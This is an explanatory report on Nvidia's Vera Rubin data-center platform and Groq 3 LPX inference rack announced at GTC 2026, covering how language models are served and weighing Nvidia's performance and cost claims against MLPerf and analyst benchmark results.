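# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and Groq 3 LPX racks, announced at GTC 2026

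## What Nvidia announced on March 16, 2026, and how language models are served

Vera Rubin is a data-center platform from the American chip company Nvidia for training and running artificial-intelligence models. It is named after the astronomer Vera Rubin. The platform consists of seven chips and comes in five kinds of rack, the tall cabinets that hold a data center's machines. Nvidia presented it in this form on March 16, 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, California, as the successor to Blackwell, whose racks it had shipped since 2024. The newest part is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack whose chips only do inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.

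GTC is Nvidia's yearly conference for developers, researchers and customers. Nvidia (2026) expected more than 30,000 attendees and planned over 1,000 sessions for the 2026 event, which ran from March 16 to 19. Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, gave the keynote on the first day. According to Nvidia's live coverage (2026), besides Vera Rubin, he showed DLSS 5, which uses neural networks to render game graphics, and outlined Feynman, the next major chip architecture. He also introduced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partners working on open AI models, and said he expected at least a trillion dollars of revenue from 2025 through 2027.

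### Seven chips in five racks

Nvidia's launch release (2026) lists seven chips, all of which have direct predecessors in the Blackwell generation except the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). Nvidia and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describe each chip's job as follows.

| Chip | Job |
|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Does most of the arithmetic in training and inference |
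| Vera CPU | Schedules work for the GPUs and runs ordinary programs |
| NVLink 6 switch | Joins the 72 GPUs of a rack so that they can work as one machine |
| ConnectX-9 network card | Connects GPUs to machines in other racks |
| BlueField-4 data processor | Takes networking, storage and security work off the CPUs and GPUs |
| Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch | Carries traffic between racks |
| Groq 3 LPU | Speeds up the writing of output, using very fast memory on the chip itself |

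The release has all seven "in full production", although it promises products to customers only for the second half of 2026. In its technical article on the racks, Nvidia assigns them these roles:

| Rack | Main contents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | Training, and the main work of inference |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 Groq 3 LPUs | Faster output, in tandem with the NVL72 |
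| Vera CPU | 256 Vera CPUs | Running the programs that AI agents write or call |
| BlueField-4 STX | BlueField-4 processors and storage | Keeping models' working memory outside the GPUs |
| Spectrum-6 SPX | Spectrum-6 switches | Linking all the other racks |

Forty racks of these kinds make up what Nvidia calls a POD, a group that it designed to work as one system.

When Nvidia (2026) launched the platform on January 5 at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, it had six chips and no LPU. On March 16, Nvidia added a note about a seventh chip to the top of its January article on the six. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reported that Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, told journalists that work on the new rack began only after Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq in December 2025. Nvidia already had a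 GPU that could do every part of inference, but it wanted another chip beside it because of how language models generate text.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. It has a stack of layers, usually several dozen, each with two parts. Attention relates the current token to the ones before it. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each token separately. Both parts multiply the numbers that represent a token by weights, which are large tables of numbers set during training and fixed afterward. According to Patel and Singh's 2026 survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the FFN holds about two-thirds of the weights in a typical layer.

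A server turns a prompt into an answer in this order:

1. It splits the prompt into tokens and runs them all through the layers in one parallel pass. This phase is prefill.
2. In each layer, attention computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The server stores them, because every later token will need them. The store is the KV cache.
3. The pass ends with a probability for each token that could come next, and the server picks one.
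4. Decode begins. The server runs that single new token through all the layers. Attention compares it with the stored keys, mixes the stored values according to the match, and adds the new token's own key and value to the cache. The FFN does its part, and out comes the next token.
5. The server repeats the decode step until the answer ends.

A thousand-token answer therefore takes one prefill pass and about a thousand decode passes, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes.

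The KV cache saves the server from recomputing the whole text at every step, but it takes up room. Patel and Singh give its size for one user as

$$\text{KV cache in bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times 2$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of key-value heads (parallel strands of attention, each with its own keys and values), *d* the length of one key or value, and *n* the number of tokens so far. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, this comes to 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000, beside 140 gigabytes of weights. Each additional user needs a separate cache. Model designers have worked hard to shrink it: the Llama figure is already low because groups of attention heads share their keys and values, and the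 Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses them further, to roughly a tenth of what the original design needed.

Many large models also replace the FFN in a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of separate feed-forward networks called "experts". A small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. This reduces arithmetic but not the memory space required, since the next token may need different experts and all of them must stay loaded.

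### Why decode waits for memory

During prefill, a GPU fetches each weight from memory once and uses it on every token of the prompt, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode for a single user, it must fetch each weight again for every token. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because the memory on the processor itself is far too small to hold them.

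How long a decode step must take follows from a short formula. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch, writes it for the simplest case, a model on one GPU with short texts:

$$t = \max\left(\frac{p \cdot N}{B},\ \frac{2 \cdot N \cdot b}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* is the number of bytes per weight, and *B* is the memory bandwidth, so *pN* is the number of bytes to fetch. The second term is the time the arithmetic takes, which is two operations per weight for each of *b* users, divided by the GPU's speed *C* in operations per second. Fetching and computing overlap, so the total time is that of the slower one.

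A dense model (one without experts) the size of Gemma 4 31B, which Nvidia later ran on its Groq rack, has 31 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 31 gigabytes. In March, Nvidia listed the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading all the weights for one token takes 1.4 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 710 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that token is 62 billion operations, which would take 3.5 microseconds at the 17.5 quadrillion operations per second that Nvidia lists for one-byte precision. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99 percent of that 1.4 milliseconds.

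The 22 TB/s figure may be too high. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the first Rubin GPUs to ship with closer to 20 TB/s, because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia had asked for. In July Nvidia still listed "up to 22 TB/s", but by November its product page listed 19.2. At 19.2 TB/s, the read takes 1.6 milliseconds and the ceiling drops to about 620 tokens per second. Real software also falls short of peak bandwidth, and the formula leaves out the time for reading the KV cache.

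Storing each weight in half a byte doubles the ceiling but may make the answers worse. A small, fast model can also draft several tokens for the large model to check in a single pass, so that one read of the weights yields more than one token. Finally, a server can split the weights across several GPUs, so that each reads only its share.

Spreading a model across GPUs gives less than a proportional speedup, because the GPUs must combine their partial results several times in every layer. Erdil assumes four such exchanges per layer and about one microsecond for each hop between neighboring GPUs, a figure from older Nvidia hardware. If the 31-billion-weight model has 60 layers, Erdil's approximation gives about 0.8 milliseconds per token on four Rubin GPUs, compared with 1.4 on one. Sixteen GPUs would need about 1.5 milliseconds, because the exchanges would add more time than dividing the reading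 of the weights saves. NVLink 6 may well take less than one microsecond per hop, which would raise the optimal number of GPUs, but adding GPUs beyond that number would still slow the model down.

To increase bandwidth, the Groq chip uses on-chip memory that delivers 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times the Rubin GPU's March figure, but holds only half a gigabyte.

### One read of the weights, many users

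A GPU that serves a single customer at 710 tokens per second leaves its arithmetic units idle almost all the time, so selling text this way would be very expensive. Operators avoid this by batching, in which the GPU processes the next token of many users in the same step and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention (2026)* compares this to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders.

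In Erdil's simple case, a step takes 1.4 milliseconds whether it serves one user or a hundred, because the read takes longer than the arithmetic. Setting the two terms of the formula equal gives the critical batch size, *pC*/2*B*, at which both take the same time. For the Rubin GPU, this is about 400 users. Beyond that, each additional user slows the step for everyone, and the cost per token stops falling.

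Attention spoils this picture. Users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation and so a separate KV cache, which the GPU must read in full at every step. Suppose each cache holds 5 gigabytes, about what Llama 3 70B stores for 15,000 tokens. The 31-billion-weight model on one Rubin GPU, still at 22 terabytes per second, then behaves like this:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total |
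|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 GB | 1.6 ms | 610 | 610 |
| 10 | 81 GB | 3.7 ms | 270 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 281 GB | 12.8 ms | 78 | 3,900 |

Going from one user to ten more than quadruples total output but cuts each user's speed by more than half. Going from ten to fifty adds only 44 percent to total output and cuts each user's speed by another 71 percent. Fifty is also about the limit, since the GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs (2025)* reports the same pattern from measurements, with total output rising with diminishing returns and each decode step taking longer as the batch grows.

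Power supply limits data centers, so operators usually state the total as throughput per megawatt, which is the tokens per second for all users divided by the power drawn. The GPU reads memory at full speed in every row of the table, and its power draw should differ little between rows. Throughput per megawatt therefore rises roughly with the last column, while speed per user falls, and operators choose a balance between the two. Nvidia expects customers to charge accordingly, and the projections on its product page run from a free tier to one at 150 dollars. The more expensive tiers generally use larger models and longer texts, but the top two, at 45 and 150 dollars, use the same model and text length.

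Because of this trade-off, the result of comparing two systems depends on the speed each user gets. Nvidia's best-known figure for the new platform is up to 35 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt when the NVL72 works with the LPX. In Buck's briefing, that figure refers to a trillion-parameter model that delivers 500 tokens per second to each user. If Blackwell can reach that speed only with tiny batches, its total throughput there is very low, and the ratio is much larger than it would be at the speed of an ordinary chatbot.

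### Why agents need speed per user

A chatbot that produces 80 tokens per second already writes faster than people can read. Faster output still helps agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools. An agent opens files, runs programs, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Nobody reads most of what it writes along the way, and each call to the model has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up. *CacheWise (2026)*, a study of coding agents, argues for measuring the time to finish a whole session instead of only single calls, as the usual metrics do.

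The best public data on this come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. On average, a request took 4.3 minutes and involved 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. Median output speeds were 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex.

The trace averages roughly 520 output tokens per model call, or 4,600 per request. At 40 tokens per second, writing those 4,600 tokens takes just under two minutes. Decoding ten times faster would cut the average request from 4.3 minutes to about 2.6. This estimate is crude because it multiplies averages by a typical speed, but it suggests that decode accounts for a little less than half of the wait. Faster decode saves more time on long jobs. The median request involves only two tool calls, while the longest one percent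 run to more than 80 model calls. At the same number of tokens per call, a chain of that length spends about 19 minutes on writing at 40 tokens per second and a minute and a half at 500. To argue for faster decode, Nvidia uses the example of 5,000 tokens, which take 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 1.5 seconds at the speed its Groq rack reached in an August test with Gemma 4.

Agents also make high speed harder to provide. Every call feeds the task's history back into the model. Zhu and colleagues found that the median call had 119,000 tokens of stored history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. With a cache as bulky as Llama 3 70B's, that history would take up 39 gigabytes, more than the weights of the 31-billion-weight model. Six such users would nearly fill a Rubin GPU's memory, and batching would save little, because most of the data in each read would be caches, which users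 don't share. The problem is much smaller for models with compressed caches.

Much of the rest of the wait occurs outside the GPU. In the trace, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of all calls but 85 percent of tool time. Tools mostly run on CPUs, and Buck gave this as the reason for a rack full of CPUs, because expensive GPUs sit idle while an agent waits for a program to compile.

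Pauses by the user also create extra work for the server. It cannot hold every conversation in GPU memory, so it discards caches that have gone unused for a while. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7 percent of input tokens still came from a cache. Most of the misses happened when the user had stopped too long to read, think or type, and the server then had to run prefill again on text it had already processed. These repeats involved 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input did. Nvidia's STX rack is meant to hold such caches until the user comes back.

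## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack: design, claims and benchmark results

The Vera Rubin NVL72 does the training and most of the inference in Nvidia's new platform. It succeeds two Blackwell racks, the GB200 NVL72 and the later GB300 NVL72, which has an improved GPU called Blackwell Ultra. In March, Nvidia claimed that, compared with the GB200, the new rack trains large models with a quarter of the GPUs and serves them at a tenth of the cost. Most of the benchmark results published by November compare it with the faster GB300, which explains part of the gap between the claims and the results.

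### Inside the rack

All three racks hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In the new one, each Vera CPU shares a module with two Rubin GPUs and exchanges data with them at 1.8 terabytes per second, so the GPUs can use the CPU's memory for data that doesn't fit in their own HBM, such as KV caches. The CPU memory is much slower than HBM, but the rack has 54 terabytes of it, about three times as much as the GB300 according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's comparison of the two racks. NVLink 6 switches connect every GPU in the rack to every other.

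A GPU calculates faster with numbers that have fewer bits, because multiplying them takes less circuitry. In its June datasheet, Nvidia lists 4 petaflops per Rubin GPU for 16-bit numbers (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second), 17.5 for 8-bit numbers, and 35 for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, in which each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. These figures are "dense", meaning the chip does all of the arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for NVFP4 inference, but that figure is "sparse", meaning the chip skips some of the arithmetic.

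*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026) explains how Rubin's sparsity works. In each group of four intermediate values, the GPU keeps two, sets the other two to zero and leaves them out of the next multiplication. Earlier Nvidia chips could do this only with weights, so developers had to prune and retrain a model to benefit, and nobody did. Rubin does it while the model runs, so no retraining is necessary. As of July, Nvidia had published nothing on how much this reduces accuracy, and Ibarra and colleagues doubt that half of the attention scores can be discarded without reducing it.

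The table below uses dense figures. Where Nvidia lowered a specification during the year, it gives both values.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 compute per rack, dense | about 720 petaflops | about 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| HBM per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM per rack | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s in March, 19.2 in November |
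| HBM bandwidth per rack | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s in March, 1,400 in November |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s in March, 3 in November |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s in March, 216 in November |

The March values are in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, and the November values are on Nvidia's product page. The memory sizes of the Blackwell racks come from TweakTown's pre-launch article *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. It also lists the GB300 as 50 percent faster than the GB200, and Rubin as 3.3 times as fast as the GB300 in 4-bit arithmetic. The 3.3 ratio compares Rubin's 50 petaflops, which Nvidia now labels as sparse, with the GB300's 15 dense petaflops. Using dense figures for both gives a ratio of 2.3.

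Rubin's memory bandwidth, which limits decode, was 2.75 times the GB300's by the March figure and is 2.4 times by the November figure. Memory capacity has not grown since the GB300. From the hardware alone, one would expect a Rubin GPU to run about 2.5 times as fast as a GB300 GPU, so a much larger gain needs another explanation.

The rack is entirely liquid-cooled and has no fans. The water can enter at 45°C, warm enough for outside air to cool it again without chillers if the data center was built for this. The trays have no internal cables or hoses, which Nvidia says makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster than with Blackwell. Capacitors in the rack absorb some of the sudden swings in power draw that AI workloads cause.

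Nvidia's specifications give no power figure for the whole rack. The datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for a four-GPU version, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* put the GPU at 2,300 watts after a reported increase of 500 watts. Nvidia's product page describes a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included, or 180 kilowatts per rack. Blackwell racks usually draw between 120 and 140 kilowatts.

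### Why 72 GPUs need fast links

MoE models are the main reason for connecting so many GPUs this closely. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that these take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so six Rubin GPUs could hold them, with little room left for anything else. Spread over all 72 GPUs, the weights take up 21 gigabytes on each and leave more than 260 gigabytes per GPU for KV caches.

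Spreading the experts across GPUs also makes batching more effective. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. If a GPU served 100 users on its own, it would fetch an average expert's weights for only about three tokens per step. If 72 such GPUs pooled their users and each held three or four experts per layer, each fetch would serve an average of 225 tokens.

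Spreading the experts across GPUs adds traffic between them. In every MoE layer, each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and gets the results back, which is called an all-to-all exchange. A token in DeepSeek-V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers. Sending it to eight experts at one byte per number and returning eight results at two bytes per number moves 172 kilobytes per layer, or about 10 megabytes over the model's 58 MoE layers. If each GPU serves 100 users, it sends about a gigabyte and receives about a gigabyte at every decode step.

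According to Nvidia's November figure, NVLink carries 1.5 terabytes per second in each direction, so the exchanges take about 0.7 milliseconds per step. The same traffic would take 4.4 milliseconds over the network cards that link GPUs in different racks, which carry 0.225 terabytes per second in each direction. A service that gives each user 200 tokens per second has 5 milliseconds for the entire step, though drafting several tokens at once would relax this limit somewhat. The older standard design, a server with eight GPUs, can pool users over NVLink only among those eight and must use the network beyond that.

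Delay matters as well as bandwidth because each token requires 116 sequential transfers, two for each of 58 layers. Ibarra and colleagues say that Blackwell's NVLink took several times as long to deliver a message as the links between Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Rubin shortens the delay because its GPUs exchange fewer messages per transfer.

Training involves the same exchanges, both when the model processes its examples and when it calculates how to adjust its weights. Nobody is waiting for a token during training, and Nvidia's engineers can schedule much of the traffic to run while the GPUs are calculating, as Nvidia described in June.

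### The March claims and their conditions

Nvidia says in its March release that the rack trains large MoE models with "one-fourth the number of GPUs compared with the NVIDIA Blackwell platform". It also promises that the rack, without an LPX beside it, will deliver "up to 10x higher inference throughput per watt" and tokens that cost a tenth as much.

"Blackwell" could mean either of the older racks. In the June datasheet, Nvidia specifies the GB200 for all three claims and adds these conditions:

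- The training claim is a projection. It concerns an MoE model with 10 trillion weights that has to get through 100 trillion tokens in one month.
- The throughput claim concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, given 32,000 tokens of input and writing 8,000 tokens of output.
- The cost claim uses the same model and the same lengths. Nvidia gives no prices for hardware or electricity.

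Nvidia plots the throughput of both racks at speeds from about 50 to 450 tokens per second per user. The ratio between the two depends heavily on speed, but Nvidia does not say at which speed it reaches ten.

Nvidia also doesn't state which number format it used for the NVL72 claim. In the datasheet, Nvidia makes a similar tenfold claim for an eight-GPU Rubin server and discloses that Rubin ran with sparse NVFP4 and the Blackwell server with dense NVFP4. Part of that gain therefore depends on sparsity, a shortcut whose effect on accuracy Nvidia had not documented.

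The claim that training needs a quarter as many GPUs is easier to trace. Nvidia makes the same claim for the eight-GPU server and attributes it to four times as much NVFP4 training compute, helped by more memory and faster NVLink. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 3.5 times the dense NVFP4 compute of the older NVL72 rack. To reach the claimed reduction, nearly all of the extra peak speed would have to turn into faster training, and the model would have to learn well with 4-bit arithmetic. Smaller clusters lose less time to communication, which could make up the difference between 3.5 and 4.

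### What the training benchmark measured

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, the training suite measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. A company may use low-precision arithmetic, such as four-bit, but if the model then learns more slowly, the extra time needed to reach the target counts in the result. Because chance affects how quickly a model learns, companies repeat each run several times.

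Submitters also choose how many chips to use, so the fastest time depends as much on the size of the cluster as on the quality of its chips. Each result covers only part of a training run. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million GPU-hours on older chips to train V3, whereas the fastest Rubin run on the V3 test used 71 GPU-hours.

MLCommons published version 6.1 of the suite on November 16, 2026. In a technical post on the results, Nvidia (2026) compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 on all seven tests:

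| Test | Kind of model | GPUs | Rubin's speed per GPU relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | MoE language model | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | MoE language model | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense language model | 72 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Dense language model, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5x |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | MoE language model, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4x |
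| DLRMv4 | Recommender system | 128 | 1.4x |

On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300 GPUs in 8.03, a speedup of about 1.9x. MoE models benefit most from NVLink, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because the other two MoE models sped up by only 1.6x and 1.4x. DeepSeek-V3 is also the largest model in the round and the only one on which Nvidia compared the racks at a thousand GPUs, so these results cannot separate the effect of model size from that of GPU count. All seven speedups are below the 2.3x that the dense NVFP4 figures would allow.

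These results don't test the one-fourth claim directly, because they compare Rubin with the GB300 rather than the GB200. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that in the previous round, in June, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. If that maximum held for DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 GB200 GPUs would need 12.8 minutes, while a quarter as many Rubin GPUs (256) took 16 minutes. Matching the GB200 cluster would take about 320 Rubin GPUs, a little under a third as many.

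Since the 1.6 is a maximum, the true saving on this test may well be smaller. Newer software would also have made the GB200 faster since June. But Nvidia's claim concerns a model 15 times as large and clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, where communication takes up more of the time and a smaller cluster has a bigger advantage. In June, 8,192 Blackwell GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes (Nvidia attributes the run to GB300 racks on one page and to GB200 racks on another). That is four times the speed of November's 1,024 GB300 GPUs, using eight times as many GPUs. One-fourth is therefore possible at the scale Nvidia describes, but the published results support something closer to a third, and only if one takes the most favorable figure at each step.

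Increasing the number of Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of 97 percent.

### How Nvidia "swept" the round

Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, wrote for Nvidia that the company "swept every MLPerf Training v6.1 benchmark". Vera Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven tests. The fastest time on the seventh, DeepSeek-V3, came from 10,240 of Nvidia's previous-generation GB300 GPUs, ten times as many as in its largest Rubin run. Nvidia was the only chipmaker with results on all seven tests, so it had less competition on some of them than "swept" suggests.

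Google (2026) published ten test results, some on its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and some on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. One was on the new reinforcement-learning test, in which a model writes code, receives scores for it and learns from them. The test mixes inference with training, so training chips can easily end up waiting for the code. According to 东方财富网's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes. Google ran the writing and the learning at the same time, so the training chips were waiting less than 3 percent of the time.

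Nvidia's best time on the reinforcement-learning test was 10.44 minutes, with 1,024 Rubin GPUs. Multiplying chips by minutes gives about 11,500 chip-minutes for Google and 10,700 for Nvidia, a difference of 7 percent, which is a narrow margin for Nvidia's newest GPU. This comparison puts Nvidia at a disadvantage because its larger cluster probably lost more time to communication. It also leaves out each chip's price and power draw. Schilling (2026) wrote in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report for the German site Hardwareluxx, that Google was keeping pace.

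### Ten times the throughput, against which Blackwell?

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, produced the first public measurement supporting the throughput claim. On July 21, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 had delivered ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell in a CoreWeave benchmark. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model the size of DeepSeek-V3, on a pre-production Dell rack, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

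Two days later, Ibarra and colleagues re-examined the comparison. The tenfold lead occurs at about 150 tokens per second per user, and the GB200 results used for comparison date from 2025. They replaced these results with their own July 2026 measurements of Blackwell racks and counted power the same way for every system. Against a GB300 with current software, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. The lead widened to about four times at 200 and 5.4 times at 300, but at 300 the GB300 was on its last barely usable setting, and the GB200 could not reach that speed.

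Ibarra and colleagues offer an argument for the 2025 baseline. Rubin's software was also immature in July, so the two racks could be compared at the same early stage. But someone choosing hardware in 2026 can buy a Blackwell rack with 2026 software.

Software is the largest single part of the tenfold figure. The SemiAnalysis cost estimates show this most clearly, because they cover the same GB200 rack with software from 2025 and from July 2026. At 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin's tokens were nearly eight times cheaper than the GB200's with the 2025 software, but no more than three times cheaper than the GB200's with the 2026 software. Better software alone had made the GB200's tokens at least two and a half times cheaper.

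The number format contributed little to CoreWeave's result, because CoreWeave used NVFP4 on both racks. Ibarra and colleagues also saw no sign of sparsity in the Rubin figures. Rubin could gain more speed from sparsity and from storing each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which it looks up during the multiplication. The 3-bit indexes would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,094 and speed up decode in proportion wherever reading weights is the bottleneck. Each group of 512 weights shares one table, and the model's accuracy depends on how well the eight values are chosen.

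Rubin also has a better start than Blackwell had, because it can run the low-level programs that engineers had to write from scratch for Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to grow as engineers tune those programs for the new chip. They had not independently verified CoreWeave's Rubin measurements. They also point out that the test was too simple to show Rubin at its best, since long conversations should benefit more from its memory.

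Vera Rubin's gain was more modest in MLPerf's own inference suite. In the September round, v6.1, 72 Rubin GPUs were 95 percent faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report that appears to refer to the DeepSeek R1 test. This is close to the factor of two that Ibarra and colleagues found at moderate speeds, and to what the memory bandwidth would predict. The fastest system on DeepSeek R1 was a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia's older hardware had gained up to 60 percent since the previous round from software alone. Because the rack had already appeared in the September round, as Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported, the November round that Koparkar called its "MLPerf benchmarks debut" was its debut only in the training suite and in a new suite called Endpoints.

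### The agent benchmark

A true tenfold lead over the GB300 appears only in MLPerf Endpoints v1.0. This suite sends requests to a running service, as a customer would. The requests come from coding and office tasks that an agent works through in many steps. The agent's accumulated text grows from a median of about 30,000 tokens at the first response to around 200,000 by the three-hundredth. During the runs, the benchmark checks the model's tool calls against reference values. Separate tests on real software bugs check that a faster service still solves its tasks.

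MLCommons published the results on November 9, and Nvidia (2026) presented them a week later together with those for training. For Kimi K3, Nvidia compared the most efficient runs in which users still got at least 50 tokens per second:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous queries | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second in total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
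| Wait for the first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio in the last row is 11. Per GPU, it rises to 28 because each Rubin GPU accounted for 2.5 times as much power as a GB300. The hardware specifications improved far less. Rubin has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, at most 3.3 times the 4-bit compute and the same amount of HBM. The larger CPU memory may help keep long conversations available, but it seems unlikely to account for the rest of the difference.

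The GB300's operating point explains more. With 48 queries on 48 GPUs, each GPU had one user on average, so the rack gained almost nothing from batching. It was probably near its top speed for this model with the software of the time, which inflates the ratio. Kimi K3 was also only a few months old, so there was little time to tune it for either rack. The choice of runs also makes a smaller difference. The GB300's users got 56 tokens per second when 50 would have been enough, and a setting in between might have served a few more users.

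Nvidia's other Endpoints figures are less extreme. Across Kimi K3 and two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Rubin delivers 5 to 10 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt. When both racks handle the same number of simultaneous queries, Rubin serves each user three to five times as fast. This second comparison doesn't push the GB300 to its limit in the same way, but Rubin's lead is still larger than it was on DeepSeek R1 in the September round. Agents' long histories therefore seem to favor the new rack, as Ibarra and colleagues had predicted.

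As of mid-November, MLCommons had verified the GB300 results but not the Rubin results, which could still change in review.

### One-tenth of the cost

A Rubin GPU costs more to own and run than a GB200 or GB300 GPU, so its advantage per dollar differs from its advantage per watt. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost, including hardware, electricity and the data center, at $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. To produce tokens at a tenth of the GB200's cost per token, a Rubin GPU would have to produce 19 times as many tokens per hour.

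On DeepSeek R1, Rubin came closest at 150 tokens per second per user, where the GB200's tokens with 2025 software cost nearly eight times as much as Rubin's. With July 2026 software, the GB200's tokens cost about one and a half times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times as much at 200 to 250. At 350 tokens per second, Rubin was the only one of the three racks that could serve the model, and its price was $4.18 per million output tokens.

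Applying the same hourly costs to the Kimi K3 runs in MLPerf Endpoints gives a very different result. The 32 Rubin GPUs would cost $114 an hour and the 48 GB300 GPUs $113. For practically the same money, the Rubin system produced almost 19 times as many tokens, at 77 cents per million against about $14. That is better than the one-tenth figure, even though the GB300 is the stronger of the two Blackwell racks.

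But few operators would run a GB300 at $14 per million tokens if their customers could accept slower answers, because larger batches would lower the cost. If the provisional result stands, the March claim holds for operators who must serve a very large model to agents at a speed the older rack can barely manage. For a chatbot that writes 50 or 100 tokens per second with a model like DeepSeek R1, the July estimates suggest a saving of about a third.

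## The Groq 3 chip and the LPX rack

A Vera Rubin NVL72 has to fetch a model's weights from HBM at every step of decode. The Groq 3 LPX has no HBM. Its 256 LPUs, also called LP30s, keep the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor chip. Each chip has so little SRAM that a large model needs hundreds or thousands of chips, all working on the same token.

### Weights on the chip

SRAM typically uses six transistors to hold one bit, whereas the DRAM in an HBM stack uses one transistor and a capacitor. So SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte, but it sits beside the arithmetic units and responds much faster. GPUs have some SRAM too and use much of it as a cache, where the hardware keeps copies of recently used data. The time a read takes then depends on whether the data is in the cache.

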